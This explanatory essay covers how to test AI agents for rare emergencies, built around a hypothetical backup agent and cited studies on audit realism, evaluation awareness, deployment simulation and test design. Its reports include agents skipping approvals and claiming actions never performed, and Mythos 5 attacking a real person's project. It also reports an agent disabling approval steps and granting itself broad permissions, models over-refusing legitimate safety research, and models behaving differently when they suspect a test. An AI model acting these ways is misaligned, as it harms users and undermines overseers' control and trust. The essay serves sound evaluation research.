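The method clearly helps, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still recognised more than nine audits in ten. Running the tested model inside a real coding harness helped Sonnet 4.6 about as much, raising its figure from 9 to 21 per cent on coding tasks, but the figures for the other models stayed at 3 per cent or below. Some of the remaining gap may not be due to poor simulation, because the real records were 20 ordinary chats, and an audit about serious wrongdoing would stand out among them however realistic the simulation was.

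The models misbehaved in different ways when the audits became less dramatic. In the standard, more dramatic audits, much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour was drastic action nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it had documents proving wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody else to contact. The revised audits never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 reported its concerns through the normal channels instead. A tester who saw only the dramatic version would overestimate how often GPT-5.5 takes drastic action.

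Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused when the auditor announced a harmful plan openly, but it went along with similar harm inside routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. The dramatic version did not reveal this weakness. Claude Opus 4.8 also did worse in the long, realistic workflows, where it skipped required approvals and reported actions it had not performed. These failures resemble what could go wrong with the backup agent much more than an email to a regulator does.

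Making the tests more realistic sometimes led the auditor away from the behaviour it was supposed to test. For example, an auditor guided only by realism can leave out the emergency. The problem was worst with GPT-5.5, whose criticisms took the purpose of the test into account only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for Opus 4.8.

### Could an agent come to see emergencies everywhere?

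Suppose a developer has two versions of the backup agent. The less sensitive one catches 90 per cent of corrupted backups and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of ordinary hours. The more sensitive one catches 99 per cent but raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of ordinary hours. A test that contains only corrupted backups would favour the more sensitive version, because it has no ordinary hours in which to count false alarms.

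In 10,000 hours of real work, with one corrupted backup on average, the nervous version raises about 500 false alarms and the calm one about 10. The nervous version misses only 0.09 fewer corrupted backups on average, so each additional one it catches comes with about 5,400 extra false alarms. That may not be worthwhile, and engineers who receive 500 needless calls may stop answering them. Training on too many emergencies could have the same effect as selection, since the best criterion for raising an alarm depends on how common emergencies are.

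The evidence is much weaker than the argument. Souly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research they considered inappropriate. They also refused general research, but much less often. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 refused to format some text because the text described the study's scenarios. It also objected to a project that edited records to make models say they were in real use, but agreed after a researcher explained why the work mattered.

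These refusals resemble false alarms, but no evidence links them to emergencies in training. GPT-5 didn't show the same pattern, and Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often. GPT-5.5 did not carry its drastic behaviour over to the revised audits, which lacked the dramatic trigger, and this is mild evidence against the worry. To settle the question, a developer would have to train copies of one model with different shares of emergencies in the training data, then count each copy's false alarms in no-event episodes.

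### Condemning the trek and booking the ride

Critics also object that many scenarios resemble fiction. Some are fiction, such as the choose-your-own-adventure games in the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites. In one scene, a character points a gun at the player and proposes an alliance, and the model picks from a short list of replies.

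Their main objection applies even to a plausible description. A description picks out the relevant facts and shows the model that it has a decision to make, whereas an agent at work has to discover both. Their example is a model about to be replaced. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then answers whether it will. In the agent's version, the only news of the replacement is a cheerful email about an upgrade, among messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy and a folder of deployment instructions, and nobody mentions copying.

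Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that answering questions about a situation differs from acting in it in what the model reads, what it can do, how its surroundings respond and how it processes the situation. They accept that their argument is preliminary and that only experiments can show how well a model's answers predict its actions.

Models that condemned elephant trekking when asked about it booked elephant rides when they worked as travel agents. In the booking test, described in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) gave ten models booking tools and requests that never mentioned animal welfare. Each of the 13 scenarios offered six to eight activities, at least one of which exploited animals. Random choice would have avoided those activities 65 per cent of the time. Nine models did significantly worse, and the best, Claude Opus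 4.8, avoided them 64.7 per cent of the time. In the scenario with elephant rides in Thailand, the average was 45 per cent.

The models had the relevant knowledge. In *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?*, a summary of the research, Woodward, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) note that the models can explain the objections to bullfighting when asked. When the system message said that the travel company cared about "the people, animals, and places" a trip affects, the share of harmless bookings rose by an average of 48 percentage points.

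The comparison has weaknesses. Brazilek and colleagues deliberately made the harmful activity the closest match to the user's request, so an agent that booked it may just have been doing what the user wanted. They have no figures for human travel agents in the same position. The results also depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. The models avoided harm in 83 per cent of runs in which the user wanted to see dolphins in Hawaii, but in only 1 per cent of those set around marine parks in Orlando.

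Even so, the gap between answering and acting is relevant to the backup agent. Any capable model will say no if someone asks whether to delete the last good copy when the newest backup is corrupted. But when the agent reads the hourly log, no one asks it that question, so it has to notice the problem itself.

A real, high-stakes incident provides stronger evidence. In July 2026, during a hacking exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a project run by a real person uninvolved in the exercise. It wrongly described its targets as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation in a simulator. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of the agent's earlier work, all suggesting or stating that the person was real and uninvolved.

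With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. When it resumed the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. With a further section that prohibited attacking, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. A questionnaire would therefore have been badly misleading about how these models act.

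The incident also shows how an agent can become more dangerous when it suspects it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 often argued that the project's owner must be artificial because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. But Mythos 5 was in fact being tested, so the case doesn't show that an agent doing ordinary work would make the same mistake.

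### In defence of the stress test

A stress test doesn't have to resemble an average day, because it measures what an agent does *given* an emergency. For that purpose, a hundred emergencies are better than two. A test contains too many emergencies only if someone treats its score as the rate to expect in real use, someone relies on it to choose or train an agent without checking for false alarms, or the agent can tell from the emergencies that it is being tested.

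Stress tests are also good at finding failures. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared longer audits with many attempts to more realistic audits, using about the same amount of computing for each. The worst attempt from the longer audits showed more worrying behaviour. The researchers recommend the longer audits to testers who want to find as much misbehaviour as possible, and the more realistic ones to testers who worry that a model is adjusting its behaviour for the test.

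An implausible scenario can still be worth including. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a test of how models behave under pressure, argues this about its edge cases. Human raters gave 100 of its scenarios an average of 4.1 out of 5 for overall realism, and the edge cases scored lower on plausibility. A corrupted backup at the worst possible moment would presumably score low too, but the company still needs to know about it. However, human ratings don't show whether a model would find the scenarios convincing.

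Awareness of being tested does not always change a model's behaviour. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes experiments that edited a model's reasoning. Covert misbehaviour became more common when his team removed remarks about being tested and less common when they inserted them. Both changes were clear but partial, so awareness was only one influence on what the model did. Removing the remarks may also have left some unspoken awareness, in which case the experiment understates the effect. Hobbhahn also reports that mentions of being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over one training run, so even a partial effect could matter more as training continues.

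How a tester should interpret a result depends on how an agent's behavior changes when it suspects a test. If it behaves better, its failures in tests are more worrying and its successes less reassuring. If it behaves worse because it thinks nothing is real, its failures may make real use look more dangerous than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such failures as important evidence, because some models also say they are in a simulation in real use.

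A good result is harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the recreated incident, but this may be partly because it suspected that its alignment was being tested more often than earlier models did. GPT-6 Astra was so aware of the simulation that the researchers excluded its results from that comparison.

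## Can records of real use make tests more representative?

Developers can make a test more representative by building it from records of real use. A company with millions of users can take the requests they sent to its last model and have the next model answer them before release. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. It gives useful forecasts of misbehaviour that occurs once every few thousand messages. For an agent that meets one emergency a year, developers can use the records to recreate the uneventful weeks, but the records usually won't include an emergency.

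### Replaying old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes a method that starts with a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. The researchers cut each conversation off after the sampled message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader model counts how often each known kind occurs. The researchers use these frequencies to forecast how often each kind will occur after release, then check the forecast by running the same graders on the new model's real conversations.

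For the backup agent, the company would take a log from the old agent, cut it at hour 300, and let the new model deal with the file from hour 301.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims to have finished a task. The main results describe chat rather than agents, because Williams and colleagues left out all traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also left out business customers and conversations with attached files. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at its real rates, and made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect.

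### How good were the forecasts?

One baseline was OpenAI's existing set of hard prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. These prompts cover only disallowed content. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

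The simulation's lead over the hard prompts depends partly on one category. Three of the hard prompts' six errors were on extremist content, where no model had failed any of the hard prompts, so they predicted no change. Without that category, the simulation was right on 9 of the 10 remaining large changes and the hard prompts on 7. Because a developer can't know before release which rates will change this much, the results for all 27 changes also matter. The simulation was right on 20 of them and the hard prompts on 16.

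The simulation also predicts how often a model will misbehave in real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. But it is hard to forecast more accurately than the simplest baseline, which assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. The table shows five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

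| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. That forecast was 21 times too low, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

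Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed result. If the forecast rate is *p* and the behaviour occurs *K* times in *N* replies,

loss = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

The simulation had a lower loss than the no-change baseline for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher, so it showed no overall gain (p = 0.66). It beat the baseline for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9.

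This score depends little on rare behaviour, so a method could forecast every rare danger badly with little effect on its result. Fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking account for about four-fifths of the total absolute difference in loss between the two methods. Extremist content became about five times as common with GPT-5.4, but it contributes less than half of one per cent of the difference because it remained rare.

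### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated surroundings differ from the real ones, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. Williams and colleagues separated the two by having GPT-5.4 also replay its own real conversations. Let *F* be the forecast from the old model's conversations, *S* the rate when the new model replays its own, and *R* the new model's real rate. Then

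*F*/*R* = (*F*/*S*) × (*S*/*R*)

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of changed conversations, since the model and the simulator are the same in both runs. The second measures the effect of unrealistic surroundings. These effects can cancel out. If *F* is 30, *S* is 15 and *R* is 30, the forecast looks perfect even though each ratio is off by a factor of two.

The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and real surroundings. With a perfectly realistic simulator, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues mainly blame a difference, since fixed, between the software they used to run the model and the software that serves real users. This is encouraging for chat, but an agent's surroundings include files, servers and other people's systems, which are much harder to reproduce.

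Changes in conversations may also matter more than these results suggest, because all four models belong to one family and people used them in similar ways. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under the same model than they changed when a new model replaced it. Williams and colleagues therefore suspect they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

### Does the model notice the replay?

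Replayed conversations rarely look like tests to the model. Williams and colleagues compared real use of GPT-5.2 with simulated use and with traditional tests. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each record came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how others oversee or grade it.

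| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real use | Traditional alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls the record a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 62–76% |

The signs in the model's own reasoning were roughly 70 to 1,500 times as common in the alignment tests as in real use. In the simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. For example, the separate copy classified 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests.

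The conditions were favourable because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a pre-release test, the new model continues a conversation in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice the change in style. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the drop in suspicion came from realistic surroundings and how much from mundane subjects. Most real chats are undramatic, and a dramatic situation can suggest a test, so adding a crisis to a replayed record could bring back some of the suspicion.

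### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. If an unreleased model made them on live systems, it could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff.

They gave this simulator four aids:

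- the original record, including what the tools had returned to the old agent
- a copy of the code from that time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services

A judge model then saw the real and simulated versions of each final turn and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulated version 11.6 per cent of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5 per cent of the time, so it could no longer tell them apart. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other, and a different judge might still find flaws.

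The original record helps least when the new agent does something the old one didn't, which is often what a tester most wants to see. Suppose the old backup agent checked only a corrupted file's size, and the new one tries to restore the file. The record contains no response to a restore command, so unless the company has kept the damaged file, the simulator has to predict whether the restore fails. That prediction determines whether the agent finds out about the problem.

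OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a newer use of the method, in which GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each completed the final turn of the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Both models faced the same tasks in the same simulator, so errors that affect them equally cancel out. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap.

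One of Astra's flagged turns resembles the backup agent's work. A user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would watch for failing code checks and fix them. Astra gave the helper every available permission across several connected systems, turned off the approval step for individual actions, and scheduled it to run. Nobody had written this scenario for a test, and few testers would have thought of it.

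Neither model triggered the most severe flag, which is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the absence of this flag in 54,218 turns puts the rate of such actions below about one in 18,000 turns with 95% confidence, if the monitor reliably detects them.

The results on awareness were less reassuring than those for chat. Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks and Sol's in 2.8 per cent, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original records. Several models had produced those records, so some of the gap may reflect differences between models rather than flaws in the simulation. OpenAI considers it more informative that a judge picked the simulated version of Astra's turn as the real one 42.6 per cent of the time. But that judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra may detect things that Sol does not. When OpenAI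 left out every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags.

### Testing without private records

Outside testers rarely have access to a developer's records. Williams and colleagues tried using WildChat instead, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private records. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

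Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and that 3 per cent consist of a single greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in these conversations about as often as in real use, although the behaviour didn't exist when volunteers wrote them. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new fault in the model, as long as the situation that triggers it is common.

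The forecasts were much worse for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors for these about 37 times those for other behaviours. That is hard to reconcile with the average error factor of 3.6 they give for all eight kinds of misalignment, which include these six. The direction of the result is therefore more trustworthy than its size. They call for public records of long tasks with tools, which outside testers would need to test anything like the backup agent.

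They also used WildChat to rank models from several companies. The ranking closely matched one from Petri, the auditing tool that invents high-stakes situations, with a correlation of 0.97 across the 11 models in both. But Sheahan and Carroll suggest that common faults, such as overconfidence and going along with bad requests, may largely determine Petri's overall scores too. If so, the agreement is only weak evidence that behaviour in ordinary chats predicts behaviour in a crisis.

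### Inventing a realistic scene

Testers without suitable records can invent the whole scene and try to make it realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues had Petri's auditor revise its steps in response to criticism from a copy of the tested model, and realism improved more when they used more computing. Revising one draft repeatedly helped more than writing several drafts, but it also moved the audit further from its purpose.

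The other technique runs the tested model inside a real coding harness and intercepts the messages between them. The model sees the instructions and tool descriptions it would see in real use, but the auditor still makes up what the tools return. In coding tests, the two techniques together did better than either alone for all five models. GPT-5.5 judged the audit more realistic than a real conversation 9 per cent of the time, up from 0.1 per cent in ordinary audits.

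Weaker models are much easier to convince that a test is real. In an earlier version of the experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated even ordinary audits as more realistic than real conversations 66 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the more capable Claude Opus 4.7. A test that seems realistic to a current model may therefore not convince a more capable successor.

Many of these audits contained dramatic situations, which could have revealed that they were tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore took the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions, had the auditor invent everything that followed, and compared each result with the original session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 still preferred the invented version less than 20 per cent of the time with either technique, and combining the techniques didn't help. Since the task was the same in both versions, the invented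 surroundings must have made most of these audits identifiable as tests.

OpenAI's simulated turns did far better, at 42.6 and 49.5 per cent. The judges and tasks were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap may be because OpenAI simulated only the last turn and kept the files and the rest of the conversation, whereas the auditor had only one real message to work from.

### Crises missing from the records

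Replay can't show how a model handles a situation the records don't contain. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million.

They also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour must be for their audit to find it reliably. They assumed that the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. Keeping the overall chance of missing one below 5 per cent means that each kind can have at most a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing fewer than ten times, which requires about 20 expected cases. In roughly 700,000 conversations, that is a rate of about one in 35,000. For behaviour that testers already know how to recognise, OpenAI gives a lower limit of about one in 200,000 messages.

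A thousand backup agents would produce about 700,000 hourly records in a month, including some 70 corrupted backups. If the new model mishandled one in five of those, a full replay would contain about 14 failures, or one in 50,000 records, which is so rare that the audit could miss the problem. But if the company could identify the 70 corrupted backups first and replay only those, 14 failures would give an estimated failure rate of 20 per cent on corrupted backups, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 12 to 31 per cent. Williams and colleagues suggest a general version of this, in which testers oversample risky situations and then correct for the oversampling, as in importance sampling.

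Finding those 70 cases may be difficult. If the old agent overlooked a corrupted backup, its log probably records an ordinary success, so someone has to test the old files independently. A company with a single agent will probably have none to find, because three weeks of its records have only a 5 per cent chance of containing any corrupted backups.

Sampling only one reply is another limitation. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments with several turns, but they were predicting faults that a grader can see in one chat reply. The backup agent has about a day to notice a run of bad files before it deletes the last good copy. If it misses the first bad file 30 per cent of the time, a replay of that hour shows a 30 per cent failure rate. The company loses its data only if the agent keeps missing the problem for the next 23 hours, and one reply can't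 show how likely that is.

A new model that continues from a recorded history also inherits the old agent's actions, which some models tend to copy, and any summaries the old agent wrote, which may leave out some of the agent's rules. A replay could therefore make the new agent look worse than it would with its own notes, or better if the old agent's notes were unusually good.

The records do provide an authentic routine, and the new model doesn't have to work through three weeks of it before each staged event. It only has to read what was in the old agent's context at the end of a saved log. However, such long logs are still scarce, and the tester has to add the corrupted backup. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a method called LURE that already replays records of real agents' work and appends a test prompt.

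## How should a test with rare critical events be built and scored?

A tester who has a log of real work still has to add an emergency, choose what to compare it with, and decide how to score the agent's response. Researchers have built many parts of such a test, but apparently nobody has combined them to test an agent after weeks of uneventful work.

The closest published test puts agents in charge of live online services, such as a shop. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced about sixty faults over an hour, including faulty code, wrong settings and network failures. A random seed fixed the schedule, so every agent faced the same faults in the same order. The agent woke every two minutes, saw all the alerts so far and could restart, reconfigure or repair parts of the system. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for diagnosing faults, because successful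 repairs were very rare. The researchers deliberately set the fault rate far above normal. A test for the backup agent can also use a seed to schedule faults, but it has to add weeks in which nothing goes wrong.

### The routine, the event and its look-alikes

For the backup agent, the routine could be 480 hourly backups, with file sizes, delays and minor warnings copied from a real server's log. The agent should do this work itself, in the harness the company uses.

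From an hour chosen at random for each run, every new backup is corrupted, and the agent again has about a day to stop the deletions or call an engineer. The run should continue for another day after the agent responds, to show whether it goes back to work.

Other runs should contain either no corrupted backup or a harmless oddity that resembles one. For example, a file might be a third smaller than usual, with a note in the ticket system explaining that a colleague cleared out old records. An agent that investigates will find the note, while one that immediately calls an engineer has raised a false alarm.

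Published tests contain some of this. *SREGym* (2026), a set of 90 problems for agents that run servers, can add brief, harmless disturbances that the agent must tell apart from the real fault, but every problem contains a real fault. Maldaner and colleagues removed look-alikes from SentinelBench. For example, one task asked the agent to report messages about a failing payment system, and they removed background messages about trouble on the checkout page, which might have had the same cause. They considered such ambiguity out of scope, but a test of rare emergencies needs it.

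*ATBench* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) builds safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario from a shared outline. Its 1,000 records test models that judge finished runs, but the same pairing would work for testing agents. If two sets of runs differ only in whether a file is corrupted, any difference in the agent's responses beyond chance must be due to the corruption.

### Separating length, monotony and event rate

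Length, monotony and rare events occur together in a long deployment, so a tester has to vary them separately to find out which one affects the agent's performance.

One of the agents Tian and colleagues tested scored 38.9 in runs with five faults, 34.8 with ten and 25.4 with about sixty. The heavier load may not explain the whole drop, because the shorter runs also used different machines, intervals between the agent's turns and random seeds. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of load.

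A small factorial design, which tests every combination of a few conditions, avoids this problem. The backup agent could work through four kinds of routine:

| | No real faults so far | Some real faults so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Backups only** | Monotonous, events rare | Monotonous, events common |
| **Backups mixed with other jobs** | Varied, events rare | Varied, events common |

All four should have the same number of steps and tokens, and about one oddity a day. Every oddity in the left column is harmless, while half of those in the right column are corrupted backups. Without the harmless oddities, adding real faults would also make the routine less monotonous, so the test couldn't separate the effects of faults and monotony. Each early fault should affect a single file, so that the company loses nothing if the agent overlooks it.

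The tester saves each of the four routines at hour 48 and again at hour 480, then stages the critical event from each saved point. This makes eight conditions.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Hour 480 with hour 48 of the same routine | Length |
| Backups only with mixed jobs | Monotony |
| No real faults so far with some | Event rate |
| The same saved point with and without a reminder to call an engineer | A lost or overlooked instruction |
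| The same saved point with a corrupted, a sound and an odd but harmless backup | Ability to recognise corruption, as opposed to readiness to raise an alarm |

The design also shows whether conditions matter only in combination. Suppose the agent misses 10 per cent of corrupted backups at hour 48 in both monotonous and varied routines. At hour 480 it misses 30 per cent in the monotonous routines and 12 per cent in the varied ones. Length adds 11 percentage points on average, but it adds 20 in monotonous routines and only 2 in varied ones, so the agent has trouble with long records mainly when they are repetitive. If the reminder brings the 30 per cent back down to 10, the extra misses probably happened because the agent lost track of the instruction, not because it couldn't recognise a bad file.

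Each routine helps answer several questions at once. With ten routines of each of the four kinds, 40 in total, the tester can compare 20 monotonous routines with 20 varied ones, and the 20 routines that have no real faults with the 20 that have some. Changing one condition at a time from a common starting point would take 60 routines for comparisons of the same size.

### Many branches from one routine

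If the test system can save the agent's complete state at hour 480, the tester can start many branches from that state, some with a corrupted backup and some without, instead of repeating three weeks of work for every staged event.

Suppose a tester wants 200 trials in which a backup is corrupted after 480 hours of routine work, and each trial then continues for 48 hours. Running every trial separately would take 200 × (480 + 48) = 105,600 hours of agent time. Running ten routines and splitting each into 20 branches at hour 480 would take 10 × 480 + 200 × 48 = 14,400 hours.

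Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) already test customer-service agents this way in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*. Before each message from a simulated user, they save the conversation, the agent's state, the tools' data, the simulator's context and the random seed. They then return to a promising point and continue with a different message. With twelve conversations per task, replacing four full conversations with branches raised the failures found per 100,000 tokens from 13.6 to 16.2. The gain is modest, probably because these conversations are short and contain little routine to reuse.

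Nakash and colleagues choose the point where a new message seems most likely to change the agent's behaviour, and then use the message least like the original. This is a good way to find failures, but the share of these branches that fail doesn't estimate how often the agent fails in real use. To estimate that rate, the tester has to fix the events in advance or draw them at random. Each branch also needs a new random seed, because restoring the old one could make all the branches alike.

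A saved state has to be complete. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) describes an agent that uses a Python program to try out changes to a database. Copying only the database leaves the program with outdated information about it, while copying only the program lets changes made in one branch leak into the others. For the backup agent, the tester should also copy the agent's notes and the harness's settings.

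Engineers have built several systems for this, mainly to help agents explore alternatives or learn from them. *SPROUT* (2026), which trains coding agents, saves the files and the conversation so far after all of a turn's tool calls have finished. Each branch stores only its own changes, which makes frequent saving practical. But SPROUT restarts the machine from its files and doesn't keep what was in memory, so a half-finished backup would be lost. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) instead copies a running environment, which avoids relaunching tools.

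Saving a copy of a run can affect the run. *Planarian* (2026), which tried such copies on video games among other tasks, warns that they may alter frame timing and therefore the outcome. A tester can check for this by comparing restored branches that contain no event with uninterrupted runs.

### Error bars by routine

Branches from one routine share its history, so, as with splitting, they provide less information than the same number of separate runs.

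For example, suppose a tester runs 20 branches from each of ten routines, with a corrupted backup in every branch. The agents miss the corrupted backup in 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 16 branches of the ten routines, or 40 out of 200, a miss rate of 20 per cent. If all 200 results were independent, the standard error would be √(0.2 × 0.8/200), or 2.8 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 14 to 26 per cent. But two routines account for 26 of the 40 misses, so another ten routines could easily give a very different total.

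Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for data that come in related groups. Let *s* be 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, *s̄* the overall miss rate, *n* the number of branches and SE₀ the ordinary standard error. Then

SE = √( SE₀² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*) )

The sum covers every ordered pair of different branches *i* and *j* from the same routine. If branches from the same routine tend to succeed or fail together, the products in the sum are mostly positive and the error grows. If their outcomes are unrelated, the sum is close to zero.

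In the example, the formula gives a standard error of 7.7 percentage points. When every routine has the same number of branches, a simpler calculation gives nearly the same result. The tester takes the standard deviation of the ten routines' miss rates (25.8 points) and divides it by √10, which gives 8.2 points. With so few routines, the 95 per cent interval extends 2.26 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, from about 2 to 38 per cent. Real evaluations can need a correction at least this large. Miller found a threefold difference in a reading test that asks many questions about each passage.

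The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting it for agents that attempt each task several times. With routines as the groups, it is about 0.37 in the example. If each of *k* routines has *m* branches and the correlation is ρ, the branches contain about as much information as

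*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent runs. The 200 branches are therefore worth about 25. Adding more branches to the same ten routines could never raise that above 27, but spreading 200 branches over twenty routines would raise it to 46. A tester with money left over should usually spend it on new routines.

Comparisons within a routine can be much more precise. To measure the effect of a reminder, the tester calculates, for each routine, the difference in miss rate between branches with and without it, and then the standard error of those differences. Whatever makes one routine harder than another affects both sets of branches and largely cancels out. Miller recommends the same kind of pairing when two models answer the same questions. Free software, such as the library described in *evalci* (2026), can do these calculations, but that paper reports that researchers still publish most evaluation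 results without error bars.

### What to score

| Score | For the backup agent |
|---|---|
| Hits | Share of staged corruptions where the agent protects the last good copy in time |
| False alarms | Emergency responses per hour of ordinary work, with look-alikes listed separately |
| Reaction time | Share of corruptions that the agent handles within 1, 6 and 24 hours, where a miss counts as late |
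| Quality of the action | Whether the agent kept the good copies, told the right person what was wrong and left other systems alone |
| Reversibility | Whether an engineer could undo everything the agent did |
| Return to normal work | Hours until correct backups resume after the all-clear, and false alarms over the next day |
| Cost | Computing, engineers' time and damage |

A test should report both hits and false alarms, because both are needed to separate an agent's sensitivity from its criterion in signal detection theory. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) studied how agents respond when users challenge their answers. Agents that readily corrected their wrong answers also gave up correct ones, so looking at only one of these rates would be misleading. Requiring evidence before they gave in made them resist mistaken users, but also users who were right. Changes to the prompt mostly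 affected how readily agents gave in, and did little to improve their ability to tell whether the user was right. Telling the backup agent to be more careful might likewise increase both hits and false alarms.

Good detection doesn't guarantee a useful response. Tian and colleagues compared each run with one that had the same faults but no agent. One of their agents correctly located 40 per cent of faults, the second-highest share among agents using the same model. But users had 50 per cent more failed or slow requests with that agent than with no agent. Tian and colleagues also record how many actions fell outside the part of the system affected by the fault, which is a practical measure of quality. However, their main score doesn't penalise reporting a fault that doesn't exist.

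Reversibility matters most when the alarm is false. Pausing the deletions is easy to undo. But if the agent restores yesterday's copy over a healthy live database, it causes a real emergency by overwriting the data written since that copy was made.

A test should score the return to normal work separately, because an agent can handle a crisis correctly and then never resume routine tasks such as backups. The vending-machine agent that reported a crime to the FBI refused to do anything more, even though the business could have continued. Some lasting change may be sensible after a real fault, such as closer checks for a few days. Testers can run the following day with and without a second fault to see whether the agent has become better at detecting faults or only more likely to raise false alarms.

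### Two agents over 10,000 hours

Suppose a company is choosing between two backup agents. It expects one corrupted backup in 10,000 hours. Each miss costs $1,000,000 and each false alarm costs $500 in engineers' time. Agent A misses 20 per cent of corrupted backups and raises 100 false alarms in that time. Agent B misses 10 per cent and raises 1,000.

expected cost = events × miss rate × $1,000,000 + false alarms × $500

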